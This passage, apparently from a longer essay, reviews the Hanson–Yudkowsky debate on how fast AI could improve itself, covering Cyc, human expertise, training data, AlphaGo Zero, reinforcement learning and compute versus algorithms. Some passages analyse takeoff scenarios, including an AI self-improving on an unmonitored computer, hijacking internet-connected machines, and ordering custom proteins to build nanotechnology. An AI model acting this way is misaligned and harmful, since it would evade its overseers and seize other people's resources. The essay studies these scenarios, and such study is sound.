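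If intelligence is many separate abilities, an AI could not improve all of them through one insight. It might still improve quickly if thousands of copies could each prepare the data and exercises for a different skill. The number of skills would be much less of an obstacle to this workforce than to a lone inventor, provided there is enough compute to train on everything the copies produce.

An AI also wouldn't have to be good at everything to improve itself. One that confuses cell types on a microscope slide can still design a better training method, and that method may later fix the confusion. Uneven ability slows self-improvement only when the AI is weak at skills that AI research needs, such as choosing which experiments are worth running or noticing that a promising result is a mistake.

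Even if one ability governs all the rest, self-improvement would not necessarily be fast. Its speed would depend on how hard that ability is to raise, and each step could be harder than the last. Psychologists have measured general intelligence (g) for more than a century without finding a quick way to raise it much in adults.

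## How much a mind has to learn before it is capable

Even a mind with an excellent method of learning is of little use until it has learned something, and Hanson thought this would hold AI back. He separated a mind's architecture, the design by which it stores and uses knowledge, from its content, which is what it knows, and he expected acquiring content to be most of the work. If he was right, a mind with a better architecture would still need years of learning, whether a person or an AI had discovered that architecture. Yudkowsky expected a good enough architecture to pick up the content it needed very quickly.

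### Lenat's lesson

Hanson took the argument from Douglas Lenat, who came to it by building programs meant to make discoveries. The first was the Automated Mathematician. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls asking Lenat which theorems it had found and what he had put in, and coming away unconvinced. Lenat next built Eurisko, which could modify itself. Both programs started well but then stopped finding anything new. Lenat decided that they contained too little knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it.

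R. V. Guha and Lenat explained the reasoning in a 1993 passage. They said researchers could get only so far by adjusting "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation), and that sooner or later someone had to "bite the Content bullet" and give the system knowledge. Their own team changed Cyc's code only when a new piece of knowledge would not fit. Hanson used the passage to defend Cyc in 2008, and he and Yudkowsky reprint it.

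Knowledge helps with learning because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Suppose a story mentions that Anna left her umbrella on the train and got home soaked. A reader who knows what umbrellas are for can infer that it rained, but a program without that knowledge can't. Lenat thought that once people had typed in enough common sense, Cyc could read ordinary text, ask questions and teach itself the rest.

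Taken literally, this theory suits Yudkowsky better than Hanson. If a system learns at a rate proportional to what it already knows, then

d*K*/d*t* = *cK*

where *K* is its stock of knowledge and *c* is a constant. Knowledge then grows exponentially, just as Yudkowsky's reinvested interest did. There would be a long, slow start and then a rapid rise, unless something else set the pace. Hanson emphasised the slow start. Cyc had collected such a small part of common sense, he thought, that it gave little cause to expect human-level AI soon.

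Like Cannell, Hanson credited human power mostly to accumulated culture. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that ordinary people would still outcompete a group of humans with better brains who were left in a forest, cut off from that culture. That seems right, but an AI would not be cut off from it, because it could read.

His comparison between minds and cities is harder to answer. In an essay in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he noted that the land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised the city. Different people understood different parts of it, but nobody understood in any depth why it worked so well. He did not expect a brilliant theory of cities to let anyone build a far better city from scratch, and he thought the same of minds.

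### Yudkowsky's attack on Cyc

Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. An entry might link the symbol "Paris" to the symbol "France" by the relation "capital of". This is informative to an English speaker, who already knows about cities and countries. To test how much knowledge Cyc contained, he proposed replacing every English name in it with a random string of characters. Deep Blue would play chess just as well after this change. He said Cyc might still understand the number four, but the rest was "bogus".

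He also pointed out that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order without teaching it any geography. A chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, so he saw no reason to think Cyc had learned more from the same signs.

Hanson replied that the replacement test was too strict. A person could not hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke with a random string. As for chimpanzees, he said computers already did many things they could not learn. He thought nobody yet knew whether answering questions from an encyclopedia was the best ability to start with.

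The replacement test helps show what language models do differently. Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number as arbitrary as any random string. If the developers shuffled the numbers consistently throughout the training text, they would end up with practically the same model, because everything it learns about Paris comes from where the number for Paris occurs among trillions of others. Yudkowsky was right that the names add nothing. Cyc had too few relations among its symbols, and people had to write them. But he seems to have underrated how much a system can learn from such relations alone, given enough of them and a process that learns from them.

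### What became of Cyc

Lenat (1995) reported that after about a decade, his team had written about a million common-sense axioms for Cyc by hand. One stated that a person has to be awake to eat, and another that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Cyc had also inferred and stored millions more.

Cyc later found some commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the company Lucid adapted it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request, for example, for patients who had developed a bacterial infection after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to return candidates with its reasoning for selecting each one. But Lucid first had to add new medical information and build a new interface, so Cyc's general knowledge was not enough for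 this medical use.

Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that the project took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The number of rules may understate how much knowledge Cyc held, since one rule can replace many separate facts. Given a classification of 10,000 animal groups, for example, one rule about unrelated groups could replace some 50 million statements like "no mouse is a moose". Cyc never reached the stage of teaching itself. Lenat repeatedly predicted that a breakthrough was imminent, according to a summary by Liu quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

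Lenat died in 2023. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Gary Marcus remembers him with admiration as the first person who tried really hard to make symbolic AI work. Marcus has long argued that AI needs both neural networks and explicit symbols, so he does not see Cyc's failure as a reason to abandon symbols.

Hanson made a specific prediction in 2008 that clearly failed. He expected AIs that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. One reader of his post asked, apparently in disbelief, whether anyone really imagined an AI that would ignore Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, then to scanned books and the open web. Developers of language models later did almost exactly that. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or put it in the wrong format, but he still held that content was what AI lacked.

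### How people become expert

Psychologists who study expertise have found that people also need a great deal of content. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to reconstruct each position from memory. The master correctly placed about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces in a middle-game position on the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. The master lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random.

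So the master did not have a better memory for everything. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the board as a few familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", and remembered those. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows about 50,000 of them. The main result has held up well, though the original experiment had only three players and later researchers found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because some familiar groups turn up by chance.

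Learning patterns takes time. Simon and Chase knew of nobody who had become a grandmaster in less than about ten years of intense work, though a few later prodigies have been quicker. In 1993 Anders Ericsson and his colleagues asked violin students in Berlin how much they had practised. By the age of 18, the best students had spent about 7,400 hours practising alone, compared with 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for those training to be music teachers. The students estimated these hours from memory, and talented children may practise more because their practice goes well. A 2014 analysis by Brooke Macnamara and her colleagues found that such practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in performance at games, 21 per cent in music and less than 1 per cent in professions.

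The low figure for professions is less surprising given how little feedback some of them provide. Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews this research and cites James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of occupations. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants develop real skill, whereas stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. A forecaster deals with the same kind of problem every day and soon finds out whether it rained. An analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the right answer, so years of work make the analyst confident but not very accurate.

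Sotala's account of skill combines stored patterns with mental simulation. An expert usually recognises a situation and knows at once what to do. Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's case of a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The main fire had been in a basement he did not know about. He had recognised from stored patterns only that something was wrong. He would have had to simulate how a fire below could produce what he observed to work out that there was one.

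### Whether human limits would bind a machine

Sotala asked how far these limits would apply to an AI, starting with simulation. According to Klein, people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is small. Such simple simulations can still be useful. One professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would react to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised.

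Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so an AI might track many more causes at once than a person can, and add a new one whenever a forecast failed. Sotala warns that better hardware would not be enough for this, because differences in human working memory may reflect how well people ignore irrelevant information, and an AI would also need better methods for doing that.

The obvious objection is that some things are unpredictable for everyone. In a chaotic system like the weather, small errors of measurement keep growing. If an error doubles every *d* days, a forecast that starts with error *e* and becomes useless at error *E* lasts for

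*T* = *d* · log₂(*E*/*e*)

If *d* is two days, doubling the accuracy of the instruments extends the forecast by only two days, and making them a thousand times as accurate extends it by about twenty. This limit applies however intelligent the forecaster is.

But Sotala argues that people are often far from such limits. His evidence is a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, known as superforecasters, mostly had no special expertise in the subjects, which ranged from North Korean missiles to Greece's membership of the European Union. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. They probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others, so modest gains in judgement seem to have made their forecasts much more accurate.

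Sotala concluded that an AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that we cannot rule out its gaining significant real-world abilities in a relatively brief time. This conclusion depends on the subject having stable regularities, and on the AI having enough examples or feedback to learn them and the hardware and software to run large simulations. "Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours". Sotala's evidence is almost entirely about people, and it is more informative about how capable a machine might become than about how long that would take.

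### Learning from human writing

A comparison with children gives some idea of how long learning takes. Estimates vary, but a child probably hears between two and seven million words a year, so 100 million by the age of 13 is a generous estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model released at the end of 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for about 54 days. That is about 11 trillion words, using the rule of thumb that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word.

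| | Child to age 13 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 11 trillion |
| Time | 13 years | 54 days |
| Words per day | 21,000 | 200 billion |

The model took in about 110,000 times as many words as the child, and did so nearly ten million times as fast. A person hearing words at the child's rate would need about 1.4 million years to hear that many. Developers have since used even more text. In 2025, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train its Qwen3 models.

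This supports Hanson's view that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of content, since nobody has built a broadly capable language model without it. But much of the delay he expected disappears, because a machine can absorb in two months what people took centuries to write. The need to learn what humanity has written down in quantity is therefore a weak barrier to fast takeoff.

The ratio of words also suggests a disadvantage for machines, because methods that need so many examples are poorly suited to subjects in which few exist. An AI that made a discovery could write it up in a few pages, but ordinary training usually needs more text than that to turn a discovery into a reliable skill.

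Children show that it is possible to learn from far less text. If a machine could learn as much from each word as a child does, while processing text at DeepSeek-V3's rate, it would get through a childhood's worth of language in about 42 seconds. Yudkowsky had roughly this kind of gain from architecture in mind, and Hanson's argument doesn't rule it out.

The comparison is less dramatic when one considers that a child also sees, touches and asks questions, and inherits a brain shaped by evolution. Large models also learn things the child does not, such as organic chemistry and 100 languages. A more efficient learner might also do much more calculation on each word, offsetting part of the advantage. Researchers have made some progress on closing the gap. In a 2023 competition called BabyLM, they trained models on no more than 100 million words, and the best entries did better on a set of language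 tests than some models trained on trillions. However, those tests covered grammar and simple understanding rather than the broad knowledge that makes large models useful.

### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned Go without any human games. *More AI self training victories* (2017) reports that it played nearly five million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. The program then beat an earlier version, which had learned from human games and ran on far more hardware, by 100 games to none.

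Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. People had spent centuries building up Go knowledge and teaching it to children, yet the program improved when its makers discarded all of it. The design also became simpler, with one neural network instead of the original two. He argued that the need for human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid improvement in AI, but had not done so here. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but argued that it is equally closed for people, who still needed centuries to develop their knowledge of the game.

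Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple tools can have superhuman performance. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data better than any person does. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, but he thought most work in the economy needs complicated combinations of many tools and a lot of detail. In *How Different AGI Software*, he restated his general view that most innovation comes from detailed practice rather than targeted research.

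In one sense AlphaGo Zero had more content than any human player. Someone who plays ten games of Go a day for fifty years plays about 180,000 games, and the program played about 27 times as many. Its success showed that a machine can produce its own experience very quickly when a computer can simulate the whole situation and tell who won, but not that a good architecture can do without experience. More complicated games were harder. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II started by imitating human players, and OpenAI's program for Dota 2 learned by self-play but needed about 45,000 years' worth of games, played over ten months.

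Since then developers have applied the same idea to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer even though nobody has simulated the world. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, announced in January 2025, is a clear published example. The developers gave a language model problems without worked solutions. The model made several attempts at each one, software marked them, and training then made successful attempts more likely. The adjustment for attempt i depends on

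Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which four are right and earn a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for strong American school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

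If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It therefore has to know enough to succeed occasionally before practice can help. R1-Zero knew enough because it started from DeepSeek-V3, which had been trained on trillions of words. Human content got the model to the point where it could learn from its own attempts. This is rather like Lenat's plan, except that nobody wrote the content for that purpose.

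### How far practice on checkable tasks carries over

Researchers disagree about how much such training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), compared models before and after it. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but when each model had many attempts at a problem, the original models eventually solved more of the problems. A small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts, because the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

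1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. On this evidence, training mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already occasionally do. That is valuable, since most users want a right answer the first time, but it is less than AlphaGo Zero achieved.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a more optimistic result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model never solved no matter how many attempts it got. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply only to short training runs. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 also rose so much between July 2025 and September 2026 that it is hard to believe the models of 2026 only repeat what earlier ones could do with luck. But companies improved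 many things in those months, so nobody outside them can say how much of the rise came from practice.

Practice in mathematics can improve a model's abilities in other subjects, but developers can't count on it. Maggie Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), looked at more than twenty models tuned for reasoning and found that most of them gained little outside mathematics. They also trained one model on mathematics problems in two ways. The version that practised and received rewards kept its other abilities and often improved on them, while the version that imitated worked solutions often got worse at other things.

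GPT-6 Astra's uneven scores are consistent with this view. It succeeded on FrontierMath but did far worse than people at microscopy and pathology. This is probably not a permanent limit, because a computer could also grade answers about cell types if pathologists labelled enough slides. But the scores suggest that extensive practice at mathematics had not taught the model to tell cells apart, and that somebody would have to provide the labelled slides.

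### Knowledge that takes time to get

Some knowledge can't be looked up or simulated because nobody has yet made the observations that would reveal it. If a company wants to know whether a new drug causes harm after five years, some patients have to take it for five years. The same goes for how customers will respond to a new service or whether a bridge coating will survive ten winters. Many copies of a brilliant researcher can help a little by designing better trials and running a thousand at the same time, but a five-year trial still takes five years.

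Learning practical skills causes similar delays on a smaller scale. A factory manager learns which machine overheats in August and which supplier exaggerates. Much of this knowledge is never written down because it matters only in one place, and it keeps changing. An AI could learn it too, presumably faster than a person, but it would still have to wait until August to observe which machine overheats.

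Waiting limits the benefit of fast thought. If a fraction w of a project consists of unavoidable waiting, and an AI does everything else s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With w = 0.2 and s = 1,000, the project goes about five times faster, and increasing the thinking speed further barely helps. The AI can do better only by reducing the waiting, for example by finding a quick test that predicts the result of a slow one.

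Yudkowsky's scenario contains a delay of this kind. Hanson and Yudkowsky include his suggestion that an AI might develop nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours. An AI that had to see the result of each order before placing the next would complete about ten rounds a month. It would need one month if it understood chemistry well enough to succeed in ten rounds, but about twenty months if it needed 200, as human engineers might. His forecast therefore depends on how much an AI can work out from existing data before it tries anything, which is very hard to judge in advance.

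AI research involves less of this waiting than medicine or manufacturing, although its larger experiments still take time and compute. So the need to act and wait does not rule out very rapid progress at AI research. It would slow the later step from a system that is superhuman at research and mathematics to one that is superhuman at most things people do. It would also slow self-improvement directly wherever success means performing well over long periods in the real world. For example, to test whether a new model can run a department for a year without gradually losing track of its work, developers have to let it run for a year or simulate that year very convincingly.

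### Whom the record favours

The 2023 reviewer of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate thought this dispute was too unclear to decide for either side. The reviewer counted AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky and language models as some evidence for Hanson, and leaned towards Hanson if language models turned out to matter more for general intelligence. One commenter would have given Hanson the point outright, because the most useful systems of the time relied heavily on imitating people and rarely produced new knowledge. Another thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning should not work at all, since he had admired a project that added knowledge piece by piece.

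Later developments have weakened the argument for Hanson's view that relied on models learning by imitation. The best models now learn partly from their own attempts, and in mathematics they have gone beyond their training text. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that reality had been more extreme than he was, and that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo's speed. A supporter of his could say the same about AI progress on the FrontierMath benchmark.

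But every general system that has done this began by learning from a large part of human writing, which Yudkowsky had expected better architecture to make largely unnecessary. Nobody has trained a mind for the real world without human data, the way DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go. Hanson's view of what a capable mind needs has therefore held up better so far, though Yudkowsky was closer on how long that knowledge takes to acquire where people had already recorded it or a computer could check the answers. They would still disagree about how long it takes to acquire other knowledge, such as what people learn about a factory only by running one.

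## Whether insight or hardware was the limit

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much hardware would matter to progress in AI. Yudkowsky expected most progress to come from better algorithms, while Hanson attributed more of it to cheaper computers. Neither quite foresaw systems that learn from trillions of words and need a lot of hardware to do so.

### The desktop estimate

Yudkowsky's guess that a desktop might be enough comes from a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to forecast that the supercomputers of 2008 would match a human brain. Yudkowsky said Moravec had forecast computing power more or less correctly but had probably overestimated how much of it a human-level mind needs. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a person's could run on a desktop from 2008, or maybe even 1996, because evolution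 had not designed the brain very cleverly and slow neurons must waste a great deal of effort. He called this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

By 2013 he had a more careful argument, based on the brain's energy use. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would keep the saving and brains would shrink. But human ancestors' brains grew about fourfold while their algorithms improved, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. This is similar to the Jevons paradox in economics, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting because each unit of electricity buys more light.

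Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence had not required an exponential increase in hardware, because brains grew by a factor of four, not a hundred. He thought an AI might do much better, and contrasted the millions of years evolution took to enlarge the brain with an AI that expands onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

The argument shows that hardware and algorithms can make each other more valuable. But that is hard to reconcile with the desktop estimate, because someone who found a better algorithm would have more reason to want a bigger computer. AI companies have behaved roughly this way.

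Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". Older researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of earlier ones. He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from their knowledge and computing power.

Yudkowsky agreed that hardware helps, but thought the benefit depended on the algorithm. Deep Blue searched through possible chess positions one after another, so each further gain in strength required multiplying its computing power. Kasparov, who had learned the game's regularities, needed to examine far fewer positions. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky thought Cyc would pose no threat even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson could have accepted all of this, because his disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether good methods or the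 machines to run them were scarcer.

### Why the answer affects speed

An AI that needs only better code might improve enormously over a weekend on an unmonitored computer, since code can be changed and run again within minutes. If it needs a thousand times as much hardware, it has to buy, rent or steal the machines, or wait for somebody to make them. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and each batch of advanced chips takes months to manufacture.

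In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI avoids the delay by taking over computers across the internet. This would work less well for training a large neural network. The chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so millions of hijacked home computers would be a poor substitute for one data centre.

In 2013 he did consider a case closer to what happened, in which a large organisation ran its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start, so that nobody could easily speed the AI up by adding more. He found this hard to analyse, since he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, but he would not call it implausible. He also pointed out that an AI with poor algorithms and vast hardware has more to gain from improving the algorithms. In 2008 he had described a mind that already used huge amounts of hardware, could not redesign itself, and rose fairly smoothly to average human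 ability because its programmers kept improving it. He thought this unlikely and said that if it happened, it would count against him to some degree.

### What training came to require

AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, fits Hanson's description well. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Convolutional networks like it had been used to read handwritten digits since 1989, and the method of training them was older still. The team added useful refinements, but the network was practical because Krizhevsky wrote code to train it on two video-game graphics cards. Even so, training took five or six days. The team also needed more than a million labelled photographs,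 which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. That is a 40-million-fold increase in under eleven years, or a little over fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a lower rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models in general.

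By September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Nearly four million desktop computers, at 250 watts each, would draw as much power. A good desktop processor of 2008 performed perhaps 50 billion operations a second and would have needed about 13 million years to train GPT-4.

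Running a model takes far less compute than training it. A language model does roughly two operations per weight for each token it produces, so one with seven billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token. A desktop from 2008 with enough memory could therefore have run such a model at three or four tokens a second, and even a small modern model would have astonished people at the time. But the model would first have had to be trained on a much larger machine. A seed AI that relied on modern training methods would have to train a better successor, which it could not have done on the desktop.

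Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy use of compute to the researchers' limits, so someone cleverer could still manage with far less. The history of training runs can't disprove this, because it only includes the methods people found. But the desktop estimate was badly wrong as a forecast of how AI would arrive. Someone who believed Hanson in 2008 would have been much less surprised by the next fifteen years of spending on chips.

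### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithms have also improved a great deal. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Estimates for language models are higher and differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits a formula to data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The formula relates a model's error in predicting text to its size, its training data and the year it appeared. It implies that methods became about 20,000 times more efficient in nine years, or about three times more efficient each year.

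Ho and colleagues used a scale of general capability that they had derived from benchmark scores, instead of prediction error. They estimated a rate of about 6 times a year, and described their estimates as higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

In December 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher posted a quick analysis with much higher figures. For several levels of benchmark performance, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each level, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he considered most informative was about 60-fold.

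These estimates have very different implications for the old dispute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows by a factor of *a*, and that the two simply multiply. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for this share of the total growth:

log *a* / (log *a* + log 5)

| Gain in efficiency per year | Performance held constant | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
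| 3 times | Error in predicting text | 41% |
| 6 times | General capability score | 53% |
| 16 times | Benchmark level, median | 63% |
| 60 times | Benchmark level, weighted average | 72% |

The higher figures include improvements that the lowest one leaves out, especially from training done after text prediction. They also reflect how little compute later developers need to match an existing system. A small new model can be trained on the answers of a large older one, and its compute total then omits some of the compute that made it possible. An AI trying to surpass every existing system would have no stronger model to learn from, so the rates for catching up probably overstate how quickly it could advance.

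Even the lowest estimate, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, allows very fast progress if AI takes over the research. If AI researchers completed ten years' worth of algorithmic work in one year, the same chips would do the work of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as many. People now call this possibility a software-only intelligence explosion. It keeps the most important part of Yudkowsky's argument about speed without requiring AI to run on a desktop computer, but it assumes that AI could find those improvements without more chips.

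### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that algorithms and compute are separate sources of progress. They started from an estimate that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible. For an old method and a new one, they define a function f(C) such that the new method needs only

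C / f(C)

units of compute to match what the old one achieves with C. Earlier work had mostly treated f as a fixed number for each invention. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it grows with C.

First they removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components were worth less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all of them together was only 7.9.

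They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a fairly easy error target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extended the trend to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 and estimated that the transformer would be about 77 times as efficient.

A small difference between two scaling laws is enough to produce this pattern. If the removable error falls as C^(−b) with the old method and C^(−b′) with the new one, then f(C) grows in proportion to

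C^(1 − b/b′)

If b = 0.05 and b′ = 0.06, for example, the exponent is one-sixth, so every million-fold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage ten times larger without any further invention.

The other important change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. From 2020, many followed advice from OpenAI researchers that favoured bigger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two approaches perform about equally well on small training runs, but their performance diverges on large ones.

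Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put the transformer's share at only about 20 per cent of the total, although it warned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

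The result depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights and leading models have many thousands of times as many. It also leaves the gap between 3,360 and 22,000 unexplained. But Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that the larger number may be about ten times too high, since newer methods and bigger budgets tended to arrive together and their effects are hard to separate. A correction of that size would eliminate the gap.

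This history partly supports both sides. Two ideas produced most of the measured gain, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few insights better than Hanson's on many small contributions. But those ideas helped much less on small computers, so they mattered mainly because hardware kept growing.

The consequences for a takeoff depend on where it starts. A program on a single computer would gain little from methods whose advantage appears only at scale. A company that already owns enormous data centres might gain a great deal from one new method with a better exponent, and could do so at once. But it would have difficulty recognising the method, since the advantage may be hard to see in small experiments.

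### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train finished models. If an AI company suddenly had a million artificial researchers and no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. Or they might choose experiments so well that they needed far fewer.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into an economic model. The quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

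d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

where *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, and *F* combines them into a single quantity of effective research. The number θ sets the overall pace. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and if λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Once AI can do the research, *L* grows with *A*, because better algorithms let the same chips run more artificial researchers.

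They use a standard formula for *F*:

*F*(*K*, *L*) = (γ · *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose γ is one-half, both inputs start at 1, and labour then rises to 1,000 while compute stays the same. With σ = 2, effective research rises about 266-fold. With σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of additional labour can raise it beyond double. A smaller weight on compute raises this ceiling. If γ were one-tenth, the limit would be a tenfold speedup, which would still be a very large change for one company.

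When σ is below 1, artificial researchers eventually run out of useful work to do on a fixed set of chips. An explosion would require φ to be above 1, meaning that improvements get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human team would eventually set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which means that r, the returns to research, is above 1.

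They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If the relative price of labour rises by 1 per cent, compute per employee rises by σ per cent, so a higher σ means that compute and labour are easier to substitute for each other.

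The first estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and its estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

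A hypothetical example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using three times as much compute per employee. Compute and employees then look like substitutes, because the company has shifted strongly towards the input that became cheaper. But suppose the largest models have also become ten times as big, so an experiment at that scale needs ten times the compute and costs five times as much as before. The company now runs only 0.3 times as many of these experiments per employee, yet spends 50 per cent more per employee on them, which is what one would expect if researchers could not do without them.

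Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This matters most for the second version, where it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. The first estimate fell below 1, to 0.89, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

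This evidence is also hard to apply to an intelligence explosion. The companies were responding to ordinary changes in wages and prices, and nobody knows whether σ would stay the same if research labour increased a thousandfold.

Much depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck, but an AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments might. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's error from much smaller models is encouraging. But in the LSTM experiments, the transformer's advantage at small sizes poorly predicted its advantage at large ones.

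### Two opposed arguments from the brain

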